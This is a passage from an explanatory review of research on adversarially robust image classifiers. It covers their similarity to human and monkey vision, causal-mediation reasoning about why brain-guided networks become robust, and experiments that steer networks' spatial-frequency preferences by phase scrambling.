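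To make an image, Reznik and colleagues picked two classifiers and gave each a different target, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second. A search procedure then adjusted the input to BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of objects, to minimise

−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where f₁(A | x) is the probability that the first classifier assigns to its target A for the image x, and f₂(B | x) is the second classifier's probability for its own target B. The sum is small only if both classifiers are confident of their conflicting answers. The generator kept the results object-like, and the search needed only the classifiers' outputs, so masked gradients could not interfere with it. Sixty people then chose between the two target labels, with ten people judging each image.

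Each classifier matched individual people's choices on the images made to target it 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The majority vote of the other nine people who saw the same image matched those choices 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not meaningless to people. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3 to 54.5% of the time.

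The 50% figure is partly a result of how the images were selected. The two classifiers behind each image always disagreed about it, and people could choose only between their two answers. Every choice therefore matched exactly one of the two, so the average across the four classifiers had to be about 50% whatever people chose. The experiment could only show how the matches were divided among the classifiers. A classifier with human-like category boundaries would have matched people's choices on nearly all its images, and the other classifiers would have scored lower. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with as much variation as real people show. That classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9%.

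In the real data, no classifier won clearly, and the most uneven split between two of them was about 58 to 42%. All four therefore make confident errors on images that people find clear, and none is much closer to people than the others. The result does not mean that they would disagree with people about half of ordinary photographs.

Classifiers that were not used to make an image give a fairer estimate of general agreement. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four on images made with the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6 and 72.0%. Another 17 robust classifiers, tested on all the images, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these 17 did not agree with people more often.

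The choice of images still affects this comparison. Whenever people agreed on an image, at least one robust classifier had got it wrong, and other robust classifiers may share its weaknesses. Nobody searched for images that people would disagree about. The 14-percentage-point gap is therefore probably larger than it would be on ordinary images.

The study also had no ordinary classifiers for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training made these networks more or less human-like. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work by Tal Golan and others that compared robust models with ordinary ones on handwritten digits and small photographs. People tended to agree with the robust model. Adversarial training may therefore bring a network's judgements closer to people's, even if they remain very different.

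A plausible reason why it would stop short is that adversarial training requires a network's answer to stay the same only within a small distance of each training photograph. It does not directly constrain where the boundary between two categories lies beyond that distance, and the controversial images can be well beyond it.

### Similar decisions

A network can give the same answers as a monkey or a person even when different images are difficult for it. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared networks with monkeys using a measure that detects this difference. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in a network's or a monkey's neural activity that best separates the two. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable. A typical car lies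 far to one side, and a car that could be mistaken for a plane lies near the middle.

Qian and colleagues then correlated the two sets of positions across the images of one category at a time. This correlation rises if the two observers agree about which cars look most like planes, but not if they only agree about which images show cars. To correct for noise, the researchers split each monkey's neurons and each network's units into halves, and divided the correlation between the two observers by the correlation between halves of the same observer. With this correction, noisy recordings alone should not produce a low value.

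The recordings came from areas V4 and IT of two macaques that viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. The average correlations were:

| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| Monkey with monkey | 0.57 |
| Ordinary networks with monkeys | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained networks with monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks with different architectures more like each other, but no more like the monkeys. Robust networks therefore seem to share a way of separating categories that differs from the primate one. Among 43 ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70. The benchmark of 0.57 is rough because it comes from only two monkeys and about 100 neurons from each, but the networks' values are far from it.

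### Where adversarial training brings networks closer to primates

Other comparisons favour the robust networks. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks on images that people had also classified. For a ResNet-50 trained at ε = 4/255, the percentages of images classified correctly (by shape, in the first row) were:

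| Images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture in conflict | 17 | 43 | 78 |
| Altered contrast | 84 | 29 | 66 |
| Rotated | 74 | 64 | 85 |
| With random noise | 38 | 26 | 55 |

Adversarial training more than doubled the share of decisions the network based on shape, as people tend to, and raised its error consistency with people from 17.9% to 24.7%. But it also made the network much worse at coping with changes in contrast, rotation and noise, which people handle fairly well, so in this respect the network became less human-like. Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training also moves a network away from the width of the human channel.

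More evidence comes from model metamers, artificial images that evoke nearly the same activity in a network as a natural photograph does. If the network ignored the same differences between images as people do, people should recognise the object in the metamer too. According to Qian and colleagues' summary of a 2023 study by Jenelle Feather and others, people recognise metamers from robust networks more easily, but still imperfectly. Reznik and colleagues add that people tend to recognise a network's metamers when other networks do, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore.

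Researchers have also used networks to design images that change what people perceive or how a monkey's neurons respond. Reznik and colleagues cite several such studies, including one from 2026 by Jacob Prince and others in which adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neurons than ordinary networks did. Successful control shows that the network and the brain share some sensitivities, but not that they draw the same boundaries between categories.

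Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, used this kind of control to attack the visual cortex. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's IT. To find a good model of these sites, they compared layers of ResNet-50s adversarially trained at different strengths. A single layer of one adversarially trained network had the geometry most similar to IT's and best predicted IT's responses, and perturbations designed for that layer worked best on IT.

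This seems to conflict with Qian and colleagues' finding that adversarial training brings no gain, but the two studies measured different things. Guo and colleagues' criteria count any similarity in the activity, while Qian and colleagues' decision variable correlation counts only similarity along the direction that separates two categories, so a network could improve on the first without improving on the second.

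Guo and colleagues computed perturbations on their model of IT, showed the altered images to the monkey, retrained the model on the neural responses, and repeated the cycle over six days. They defined a site's sensitivity as the largest change in its response that a perturbation of a given size produced, divided by how much its response usually varied across unaltered images. This put neurons and artificial units on the same scale. With the smallest perturbations, people could tell altered images from unaltered ones only 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Slightly larger perturbations could make a site respond as strongly to a picture it normally responded to weakly, such as a dog, as to its preferred kind of picture.

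The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive to adversarial attacks than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The true gap between the IT sites and these two networks is probably larger, because Guo and colleagues attacked the networks with full knowledge of their weights but could attack the monkey only through an imperfect model.

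If single neurons in IT are this easy to disturb, the stability of primate vision may depend on how the brain combines many neurons, or on a later area that corrects errors. Primate vision may also be less robust than people assume, since researchers haven't attacked it as thoroughly as they attack networks. Either way, the result fits with the gains from neural guidance. An ordinary network is far more sensitive than IT, so it can gain from imitating IT, but copying the responses of single neurons may not make a network more robust than adversarial training already does.

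## What could explain the correlation?

Human-likeness and robustness are much more strongly correlated in the guided networks than in the surveys. Among the guided networks, reliance on the human channel and robustness have a rank correlation of 0.98. These networks share an architecture and a training recipe and differ mainly in what they were trained to imitate, so the differences in architecture and training that confound the surveys cannot explain the correlation. But several causal structures would produce a correlation this strong, and in most of them, making a network rely on the human channel would not improve its robustness.

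### What counts as a cause

A low barometer reading predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to explain the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in slightly different versions. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention that changes X would also change Y. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to the value x, as opposed to observing that X has that value. A storm is more likely when the needle is observed to be low, but do(needle = low) doesn't change the probability of a storm.

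For a manipulation of X to count as an intervention, Woodward requires that it take full control of X, not affect Y except through X, not depend on anything else that influences Y, and leave Y's other causes as they were. A drug trial without a placebo fails the second requirement, because swallowing a pill can help patients even if the drug does nothing. Putting a fixed blurring layer in front of a vision network can fail it too. The layer makes the network depend more on coarse structure, but, as Shao and colleagues point out, it also alters the gradients that an attacker follows. The network could then look more robust for a reason unrelated to its frequency preference.

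### Five structures

The trait may be a mediator, meaning that the training objective produces robustness at least partly through it:

guidance → preference for low frequencies → robustness

Attacks on ordinary networks put much of their power into fine detail. If training a network to imitate brain region TO made it ignore fine detail, these attacks would do less damage.

The trait may instead be a by-product, which the objective brings about but which does not itself produce robustness:

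preference for low frequencies ← guidance → robustness

For instance, guidance might make a network robust by teaching it which features the brain uses to tell objects apart. If those features happen to lie at low frequencies, the network would also come to favour low frequencies. Shao and colleagues raise the possibility that a network that learned only to favour low frequencies would rely on the right frequency range without learning which features within it distinguish objects.

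The arrow between the trait and robustness may also run the other way:

guidance → robustness → preference for low frequencies

This is plausible for shape preference, which adversarial training strengthens without any brain data. It is less plausible for the human channel, because stronger adversarial training moved networks away from the human width. (Subramanian and colleagues measured the channel with added noise, though, and the 0.98 comes from a different measurement.)

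A fourth possibility is that the trait and robustness both reflect some other difference between the models, such as data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the photographs:

human-likeness ← data augmentation → robustness

This is a serious concern for surveys of public models but much less of one for the guided networks, because controls trained with the same recipe showed no improvement.

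Finally, the two measurements may overlap:

frequency profile ← response to the attack → robustness score

Shao and colleagues measured each network's frequency reliance profile by attacking the network at ε = 4/255, applying the Fourier transform to the adversarial perturbations and calculating the share of power at each frequency. The robustness score comes from the same kind of attack. For the profiles, they kept only the perturbations that changed a correct answer, on average about 1,945 per network from a test set of 2,500 images. A robust network yields fewer of these, and probably on different images, so its profile could shift for that reason alone. The profiles looked much the same with weaker, stronger and one-step attacks, so they don't depend on the settings of one attack, but they may still depend on the use of attacks in general.

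The structures differ in what they predict for two experiments:

| Structure | Researchers impose the trait without guidance | Researchers guide the network but prevent the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Robustness usually rises | Some or all of the gain disappears |
| By-product | No change in robustness | The gain remains |
| Robustness produces the trait | No change in robustness | The gain remains |
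| Third difference | No change in robustness | The gain remains |
| Overlapping measurements | The two scores may move together, as with a mediator | The two scores may move together, as with a mediator |

These experiments can distinguish a mediator from the three structures below it in the table, but they can't distinguish those three from one another. To do that, researchers would have to make networks robust by some other method and see whether the trait appears, or hold augmentation constant and see whether the correlation survives. To test for overlap, they would have to change how they measure the trait. If the correlation vanishes when they measure frequency reliance with added noise instead of attacks, the original measurement method probably produced it.

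### A perfect correlation with a 6% share

A trait can be partly a mediator and mostly a by-product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment with the brain (A) produces both a frequency preference (F) and a more brain-like geometry (M), and that robustness (R) depends on both:

F = 2A

M = A

R = 3M + 0.1F

Four networks with different degrees of alignment would then look like this:

| A | F | M | R |
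|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9.6 |

R is 1.6 times F in every row, so the two correlate perfectly. A researcher who fitted a line to these networks would conclude that each unit of F adds 1.6 to robustness, when it adds only 0.1. Measuring M as well would not help, because F is always twice M. The equations R = 1.6F, R = 3.2M and R = 3M + 0.1F all fit the table exactly, and differ only in what they predict if someone changed F or M separately.

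Suppose a researcher sets the frequency preference F to 2 in a network with no alignment. Robustness R is then 0.2. If the researcher instead raises alignment to 1 and holds F at 0, R is 3. The frequency preference therefore accounts for 0.2 of the total effect of 3.2, or about 6%, which makes it a real but minor cause of robustness. To get the whole 3.2 from the frequency preference alone, the researcher would have to set F to 32, sixteen times the value that alignment gives it.

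### When traits work together

Imposing F and removing F gave the same answer in this example, 0.2, because the two contributions simply add up. They might not. Perhaps coarse structure helps a network only if its geometry already keeps categories apart. A model with such an interaction could be

R = M + 0.1F + M × F

At A = 1 the total is again 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2, and F and R still have a rank correlation of 1 across the four networks. Imposing F alone still gives 0.2, or 6% of the total. But holding F at 0 in the aligned network now reduces the total to 1, a loss of 69%. An experimenter who imposed F but never removed it could not tell this case from the previous one, and would dismiss a trait on which most of the gain depends.

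Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, gives the general definitions. Write R(a, f) for the robustness of a network with alignment a and trait value f, F₀ for the value the trait takes without alignment, and F₁ for its value with alignment. Then

total effect = R(1, F₁) − R(0, F₀)

sufficient part = R(0, F₁) − R(0, F₀)

necessary part = R(1, F₁) − R(1, F₀)

The sufficient part is the gain that the trait produces without the rest of the alignment, and the necessary part is the gain that disappears without the trait. In practice, each term is an average over many networks. A trait is a sufficient cause of the gain if the sufficient part equals the total, and a necessary cause if the necessary part equals the total. A partial mediator accounts for only some of the total. A trait that works only in combination has a sufficient part of zero and a necessary part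 above zero.

The difference can be large in realistic data. Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, imagines a drug that also stimulates an enzyme:

| | Cured, enzyme present | Cured, enzyme absent | Patients with the enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| No drug | 30% | 20% | 40% |

The drug raises the overall cure rate from 24% to 70%, a total effect of 46 percentage points. If untreated patients had the enzyme as often as treated ones do, their cure rate would rise by only 3.5 points, less than 8% of the total effect. But if the drug stopped stimulating the enzyme, 14 of the 46 points would be lost, or about 30%. The enzyme does little by itself and mostly helps the drug work. Pearl notes that in the extreme case, two routes can each have no effect alone but a large effect together.

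Conversely, two traits may each be enough for the whole gain, so that removing either one changes nothing. Geneticists face this problem with redundant genes, where a second gene becomes active when the first one fails. Their solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to switch the second gene off and then vary the first. A single trait can also have opposing effects. If a preference for coarse structure made a network harder to attack but less accurate on clean images, the two effects might cancel and leave its robust AUC unchanged. A null result from steering is therefore evidence about the trait's net effect in that kind of network, and weaker evidence about what it does alongside other traits.

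These shares often cannot be calculated from data alone. Pearl shows that this is generally impossible if the objective changes another variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. A brain-like geometry could easily be such a variable, since it may shape both a network's frequency preference and its robustness. Experiments on people are limited too, because nobody can rerun a patient's history to learn what the enzyme level would have been without the drug. But a researcher can train a network twice from the same starting weights, with and without guidance. The idea behind a blocking test is to hold the trait in the guided run at its value from the unguided run.

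### Why ten networks can correlate so well

The worked example had no noise, but noise changes little when one training variable drives everything. If a trait and robustness both depend linearly on A, have no influence on each other and have independent noise, then

corr(trait, R) = corr(trait, A) × corr(R, A)

If robustness correlates with A at 0.95, any other trait that correlates with A at 0.95 will therefore correlate with robustness at about 0.90, whether or not it affects robustness. Training more copies of each network and averaging their results would reduce the noise and push all these correlations closer to 1.

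The guided networks come close to this situation. The correlation of 0.98 is based on ten networks, seven guided and three controls, with the unguided baseline as the zero point. Shao and colleagues measured the frequency profile on one trained copy of each. Robustness was low in the controls, somewhat higher in the networks guided by V1 and V2, and higher again in those guided by the five later regions. A trait that is stronger in all seven guided networks than in the three controls, but randomly ordered within each group, has an expected rank correlation with robustness of 0.64. If the trait is also stronger in the networks guided by later regions than in those guided by V1 and V2, the expected correlation is 0.85, even though the trait is unrelated to robustness within each of the three groups.

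A correlation of 0.98 is higher than such coarse grouping would give, so reliance on the human channel must also follow robustness closely within the groups. A by-product could do that just as a mediator could, if it responds to the same differences between brain regions. The small p-value doesn't distinguish the two, because it shows only that the rankings are unlikely to match by chance, and under either structure the match isn't due to chance.

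The correlations for different frequency bands also depend on one another, because each profile divides 100% among the bands and a larger share in one means a smaller share elsewhere. If guidance moved power into a single band, other bands would also correlate with robustness, with the opposite sign.

A better test would compare networks guided by the same region. Copies of the TO-guided network that start from different random weights will differ slightly in frequency preference and robustness. If the preference affects robustness, copies with a stronger preference should tend to be more robust. But robustness hardly varied among the five copies that Shao and colleagues trained per condition, so this test would need many more copies. Changing the trait directly is usually more practical.

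### What the word "mechanism" adds

A trait that passes both experiments is a mediator, but researchers often want to call it the mechanism of robustness, which is a larger claim. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise stresses the parts of a system, what they do, and how their arrangement in space and time produces the system's behaviour. Saying that guidance works through a preference for low frequencies identifies a step between guidance and robustness. An explanation of the mechanism would also have to specify which units carry the preference and how their activity keeps a perturbation from changing the model's answer.

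Carl Craver later proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole system does, and engaging the system in its task should change what the part does. Neuroscientists test the first condition when they silence or stimulate cells and watch behaviour, and the second when they give an animal a task and record from the cells. For a guided network, an experimenter could silence the units that respond to fine detail and attack the network again, and record how those units respond while the intact network resists an attack.

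By this standard, a frequency reliance profile is not a candidate mechanism, because it summarises how the whole network responds to perturbations rather than describing a part of the network. A mechanism would have to explain that response. Representational geometry is closer to the network's workings, since it describes the activity of a particular layer, but it still summarises many units. Showing that either trait mediates robustness would narrow the search for the mechanism but not complete it.

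### Same function, different geometry

Geometry is the main rival to frequency preference as an explanation, and the worked example treated it as a quantity M that a researcher could set like any other. A mathematical analysis of simple networks shows why that is difficult. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear steps:

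ŷ = W₂W₁x

The input weights W₁ turn an image x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and the readout weights W₂ turn h into the output ŷ. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same, because Q and its inverse cancel. But the hidden activity changes from h to Qh.

Suppose a network passes the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) through unchanged. In its hidden layer, the third input is at a distance of 1 from each of the other two. If Q stretches the first hidden coordinate tenfold and the readout shrinks it by the same factor, the hidden patterns become (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1). The third input is still at a distance of 1 from the first, but is now at a distance of 10 from the second. The two networks would look quite different in a comparison of their geometries, although they give the same output for every input.

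Braun and colleagues derived all the weights that solve a given task with the least possible error, and asked which further requirements fix the geometry of the hidden activity. Minimizing error alone leaves this geometry almost free. In one demonstration, they arranged the hidden activity for a set of items into the shape of an elephant without changing the output. Also requiring the network's overall function W₂W₁ to be as small as possible leaves the same freedom. The geometry becomes unique only if the hidden activity and readout weights, or both sets of weights, are also as small as possible. It then reflects the structure of the task, though the hidden patterns can still rotate as a whole.

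This has a direct bearing on robustness. When random noise with variance σ² disturbs the inputs, the expected error is

(σ²/2) · ‖W₂W₁‖² + constant

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The formula contains only the product W₂W₁, so robustness to input noise puts no limit on how the hidden layer represents the inputs. The ability to generalise to new data doesn't either. Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error over P training inputs, collected in the matrix X, is

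(1/2P) · (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant)

Here the hidden activity W₁X and the readout weights W₂ contribute separately to the error. In the example with three inputs, the stretch leaves ‖W₂W₁‖² at 2 but raises ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² from 6 to about 203. The stretched network is as robust to input noise as the original but far more sensitive to noise in its weights. Only the solutions with the smallest hidden activity and readout weights minimise the error from weight noise, and the task determines the geometry of these solutions.

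Braun and colleagues found much the same in small non-linear networks that classify handwritten digits. They changed the hidden activity for 1,024 images until it formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's outputs on any of the training set. In further tests they rescaled hidden units, duplicated them or added idle ones, again without altering the network's function. None of these changes made the network more sensitive to noisy inputs, but all made it more sensitive to noise in the weights, although duplication had the smallest effect.

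The analysis covers random noise, but part of it also applies to adversarial attacks. An attacker who can compute exact gradients needs only the function from image to output, so two networks that compute the same function have the same adversarial perturbations, whatever their hidden geometry. A brain-like geometry in a given layer therefore can't be strictly necessary for adversarial robustness. If it matters, it is because networks that acquire it through ordinary training also tend to compute a more robust function. That is plausible, because weight decay and perhaps gradient descent itself favour small weights, so trained networks are likely to be near the solutions whose geometry reflects the task. But an experimenter who imposes a geometry has to make sure that the function changes too, because otherwise adversarial robustness can't change.

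Frequency preference does not have this problem. A reliance profile depends only on the function from image to output, so no rearrangement of the hidden layer can alter it. Researchers have to change what the network computes to change the profile, and they can then check whether robustness changes too.

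## Does changing a network's frequency preference directly make it robust?

In 2026, Shao and colleagues tested the frequency explanation directly. They measured how neural guidance changes the frequencies a network relies on, then gave ordinary networks a similar preference without brain data and attacked them. If the preference produced most of the guided networks' robustness, these networks should have become robust too. But steering towards the human channel made networks easier to fool, and steering towards low frequencies helped only modestly.

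The study covers two preferences because earlier work had pointed to both. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, proposed that networks trained to imitate mouse or monkey cortex are more robust partly because they favour low frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues pointed instead to the human channel, which lies at higher frequencies. Experiments that blur images cannot separate the two, because a blur weakens fine detail gradually. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels leaves gratings with half their strength at 28 cpi, a quarter at 40 cpi and 6% at 56 cpi. A network trained on such images still receives part of the human channel, so a gain in robustness could come from either band.

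### From attacks to a frequency profile

Shao and colleagues measured frequency reliance from the spectra of successful attacks, on the reasoning that a tightly limited attacker favours the changes to which the network is most sensitive. Li and colleagues had compared networks in this way before, using a single number, the frequency below which half of the power lies. Shao and colleagues kept the whole spectrum. For each successful perturbation they computed

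P(u, v) = ⅓ Σ_c |F(τ_c)(u, v)|²

where τ_c is the perturbation in one colour channel (red, green or blue) and F is the Fourier transform. They combined all gratings of the same frequency, whatever their orientation, and divided by the total power. The average over all of a network's successful perturbations is its frequency reliance profile.

The paper describes the combining step inconsistently, as adding up the power at each frequency in the results section and as averaging it in the methods section. The difference matters because an image contains many more gratings at high frequencies than at low ones. If a perturbation contained every grating at equal strength, the octave from 56 to 112 cpi would hold four times as much power as the human channel under addition, but only twice as much under averaging. The calculation is the same for every network, so the choice probably has little effect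 on comparisons between networks.

Shao and colleagues then divided the profile into six bands. Five are octaves between 3.5 and 112 cpi. The sixth takes in everything below 3.5 cpi, where an image contains only 18 different gratings. In each band they subtracted the unguided baseline's share of the power from the network's share. If the baseline had 20% of its power in the human channel and a guided network had 22% (invented numbers), the shift would be 2 percentage points. Finally, they correlated these shifts with the gains in robustness across the seven guided networks and three controls. They discuss four of the bands:

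| Band (cpi) | Rank correlation with robustness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 | 0.033 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 | below 0.001 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 | 0.004 |

Guided and unguided networks had the same broad profile, with little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the highest. Guidance changed this profile fairly little. Every guided network relied less than the baseline on the highest-frequency octave, and networks guided by later brain regions relied more on the human channel and on the lowest frequencies. The profiles were very similar when attacks limited the combined size of all the pixel changes rather than the largest single change.

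The negative correlation at 7 to 14 cpi fits poorly with the simple rule that coarse structure is good and fine detail is bad, and Shao and colleagues see it as a reason not to divide the spectrum into just "low" and "high". But it is the weakest of the four results, and with six bands tested, its p-value of 0.033 would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

### Phase scrambling

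Shao and colleagues steered a network toward a chosen frequency band by altering some of its training photographs. They randomised the phases of the gratings outside that band, without changing the strength of any grating. A scrambled photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog", but only the chosen band still shows the dog, so the network has to use that band and give less weight to the rest to classify the image correctly.

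The new phase of each grating is

φ′(u, v) = ∠[ M(u, v) · e^(iφ(u, v)) + (1 − M(u, v)) · e^(iφᵣ(u, v)) ]

where φ is the original phase, φᵣ is a random one, and ∠ takes the angle of the resulting complex number. The mask M sets how much of the original phase survives at each frequency, from 1 (all of it) to 0 (none). The altered image combines the new phases with the original amplitudes A:

x′ = F⁻¹( A(u, v) · e^(iφ′(u, v)) )

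Suppose a grating's original phase is 0° and its random phase is 90°. If M is 0.8, the new phase is 14°, so the bars move by only 4% of a cycle. If M is 0.5, the new phase is 45°, midway between the two. If M is 0.2, it is 76°, close to the random phase. Because M changes gradually with frequency, phases near the edge of a band are partly scrambled, with no sharp cutoff.

Researchers more commonly steer a network by filtering the training images, which removes the unwanted frequencies instead of scrambling them. Shao and colleagues also tried this, but it worked poorly. Filtering for the human channel shifted reliance only slightly, and filtering for the lowest frequencies raised reliance mostly in octaves outside the intended range.

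They suggest that filtering only makes the other frequencies unavailable. For example, a unit that responds to fur texture is inactive on a filtered image because the texture is missing, so it does no harm. The network can still use it for the unfiltered photographs in the training set. In a scrambled image, the fine gratings are present at full strength but no longer line up into fur, so the unit may respond to a meaningless pattern. Training can then lower the loss by reducing the unit's influence.

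### Which bands, and how many images

The study compared four masks. Each had a weak and a strong version, which differed in the share of training images that Shao and colleagues scrambled:

| Condition | Frequencies that keep their phase | Overlap with the human channel | Images scrambled (weak, strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human channel | One octave in the middle of the range | Full | 30%, 50% |
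| Lowest frequencies | Below about 3.5 cpi | None | 30%, 50% |
| Fixed Gaussian | Low frequencies, with M falling to 0.5 at 28 cpi | Partial | 30%, 50% |
| Mixed Gaussian | Low frequencies, with M falling to 0.5 somewhere between 5 and 42 cpi | Partial | 31%, 80% |

The two Gaussian conditions use masks from earlier blurring experiments, but they scramble the higher frequencies instead of blurring them away. They allow a comparison with those experiments and leave the network more to learn from than keeping only the phases below 3.5 cpi, which destroys most of the structure in a photograph.

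The fixed mask corresponds to a blur with σ = 1.5 pixels, taken from Li and colleagues. They chose it so that their blurred network would match the clean accuracy of other robust networks on CIFAR-10, about 90%, although Shao and colleagues describe it as the setting that gave the greatest robustness. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so the same blur halves contrast at 4 cpi on them, compared with 28 cpi on ImageNet photographs. The blur therefore preserves far more of the detail that matters for recognising objects in ImageNet photographs.

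The mixed condition follows an experiment by Hojin Jang and Frank Tong that used several strengths of blur to approximate human visual experience. Each scrambled image gets one randomly chosen mask. In the weak version, about 70% of the scrambled images get the mildest mask, equivalent to σ = 1. In the strong version, masks equivalent to σ = 1, 2, 4 and 8 each apply to 20% of all training images. This means 80% of the training images are scrambled, compared with 50% in the other strong conditions, so any advantage of the strong mixed condition may come partly from its larger share of scrambled images.

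Shao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on the same 50 ImageNet classes as in the guidance experiments, using colour photographs, whereas much of the earlier work used greyscale ones. They trained every network for 60 epochs (passes through the training set) with the same settings, and repeated the training from five random starting points per condition. They trained baseline networks the same way but without scrambled images. All networks started from random weights, because pretrained networks kept their existing frequency preferences even when further training could change every layer. The test set of 2,500 photographs contained no scrambled images, so differences in robustness reflect what the networks had learned.

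### Where the human-channel mask lies

The mask for the human channel is a bell curve on an octave scale:

M(f) ∝ exp( −(log₂ f − μ)² / 2σ² )

with μ = 4.5 and σ = 0.4246. Shao and colleagues took these values from Subramanian and colleagues' measurements on people and scaled the curve so that its peak is 1. The width is right, since this σ gives a band of exactly one octave at half height. The centre depends on how one counts octaves.

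Subramanian and colleagues measure μ in octaves above their lowest noise band, which is at 1.75 cycles per image (cpi). The centre frequency in their supplement is therefore 1.75 × 2^μ, so μ = 4.5 gives 39.6 cpi, the middle of the human channel. The formula in the steering paper defines f in cpi but has no factor of 1.75. Taken literally, it puts the peak at 2^4.5, or 22.6 cpi. The band at half height would then run from 16 to 32 cpi instead of 28 to 56. At 39.6 cpi the mask would be only 0.16, so the middle of the human channel would be almost completely scrambled.

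This may be only a typo in the printed formula. Shao and colleagues report that reliance rose in the targeted range, which fits the correct centre. But if the code used the formula as printed, the experiment steered networks mostly towards the octave below the human channel, and its clearest result would be about a different band. It would be worth checking the released code before building on that result.

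### Rival predictions

The four conditions lead to different predictions, depending on which band matters:

| If robustness comes from | Human channel condition | Lowest frequencies condition | Gaussian conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human channel | Largest gain | No gain | Smaller gain |
| Low frequencies | Little or no gain | Gain | Gain |
| Both | Some gain | Some gain | Largest gain |
| Neither | No gain | No gain | No gain |

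The Gaussian conditions are informative because they preserve both low frequencies and part of the human channel. Comparing the two doses is a further check, because if a frequency preference affects robustness, the strong version of a condition should have a larger effect than the weak one.

### What steering did to robustness

Networks steered towards the human channel were markedly less robust to PGD attacks than the baseline, the opposite of what one would expect from the correlation of 0.98. The strong dose lowered robustness more than the weak one, which suggests that the training itself caused the harm. Shao and colleagues repeated the profile measurement on the steered networks and found more reliance on the targeted band, so they rule out failed steering as the explanation. Part of the fall could come from lower accuracy on clean images.

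Networks trained in the low-frequency conditions were about as robust as the baseline or slightly more so. The largest gains came from the strong versions of the lowest-frequencies and mixed Gaussian conditions. The strong lowest-frequencies condition scrambles the whole human channel, so its gain cannot depend on information there. This also answers the question about the blurring experiments, since it shows that low-frequency training can improve robustness without the leftover part of the human channel.

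Even this modest gain depends on the steering method. None of the filtered networks was more robust than the baseline. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same project, also reports no gain in any condition after steering networks with filters and with noise that suppressed chosen frequency bands. A low-frequency preference may need to be strong and fairly precise to improve robustness, or phase scrambling may have an additional effect that the other methods lack.

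The single-band conditions also did not test whether a network needs to rely on both the human channel and the lowest frequencies to be robust. Guided networks rely more on both, but the networks steered towards low frequencies relied less on the human channel. Shao and colleagues therefore trained networks in a combined condition, in which each scrambled image kept either the human channel or the lowest frequencies, with equal probability. These networks had to learn to use both bands across the training set.

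Reliance on both bands rose, and the resulting frequency profile was the closest of any condition's to that of the guided networks. The networks were still less robust than the baseline, so any benefit from the low frequencies was too small to offset the harm from human-channel training. This is strong evidence against the idea that guided networks are robust simply because of their frequency profile.

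### Scrambling one band and keeping the rest

A band could be unhelpful as a target and still contain information that a network needs. To check this, Shao and colleagues inverted the masks, replacing M with 1 − M, to scramble only the chosen band. They trained one set of networks on images with the human channel scrambled, and another on images with frequencies below 3.5 cpi scrambled.

Both sets became less robust than the baseline. Scrambling the human channel did less damage than scrambling the lowest frequencies, even though the human channel contains roughly 3,700 gratings and the low-frequency band only 18. Those 18 gratings carry the broad layout of light and dark, and Li and colleagues note that natural images vary most at low frequencies.

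Shao and colleagues conclude that the human channel is at most weakly necessary for robustness. They add that a network deprived of one frequency band can rely more on others, including fine detail. Some of the damage may therefore come from this substitution rather than from losing the band, which would further weaken the case for the human channel.

None of these networks had neural guidance, so this was not a blocking test and does not show whether guided networks need their frequency preference to be robust.

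### Similarity to the brain

Two networks can both depend on the human channel but use different features within it. For example, one might use the outline of an animal's body while the other uses the spacing of the fence posts behind it. If steered networks pick the wrong features, as Shao and colleagues suspected, their representational geometry should differ from the brain's about as much as it did before steering.

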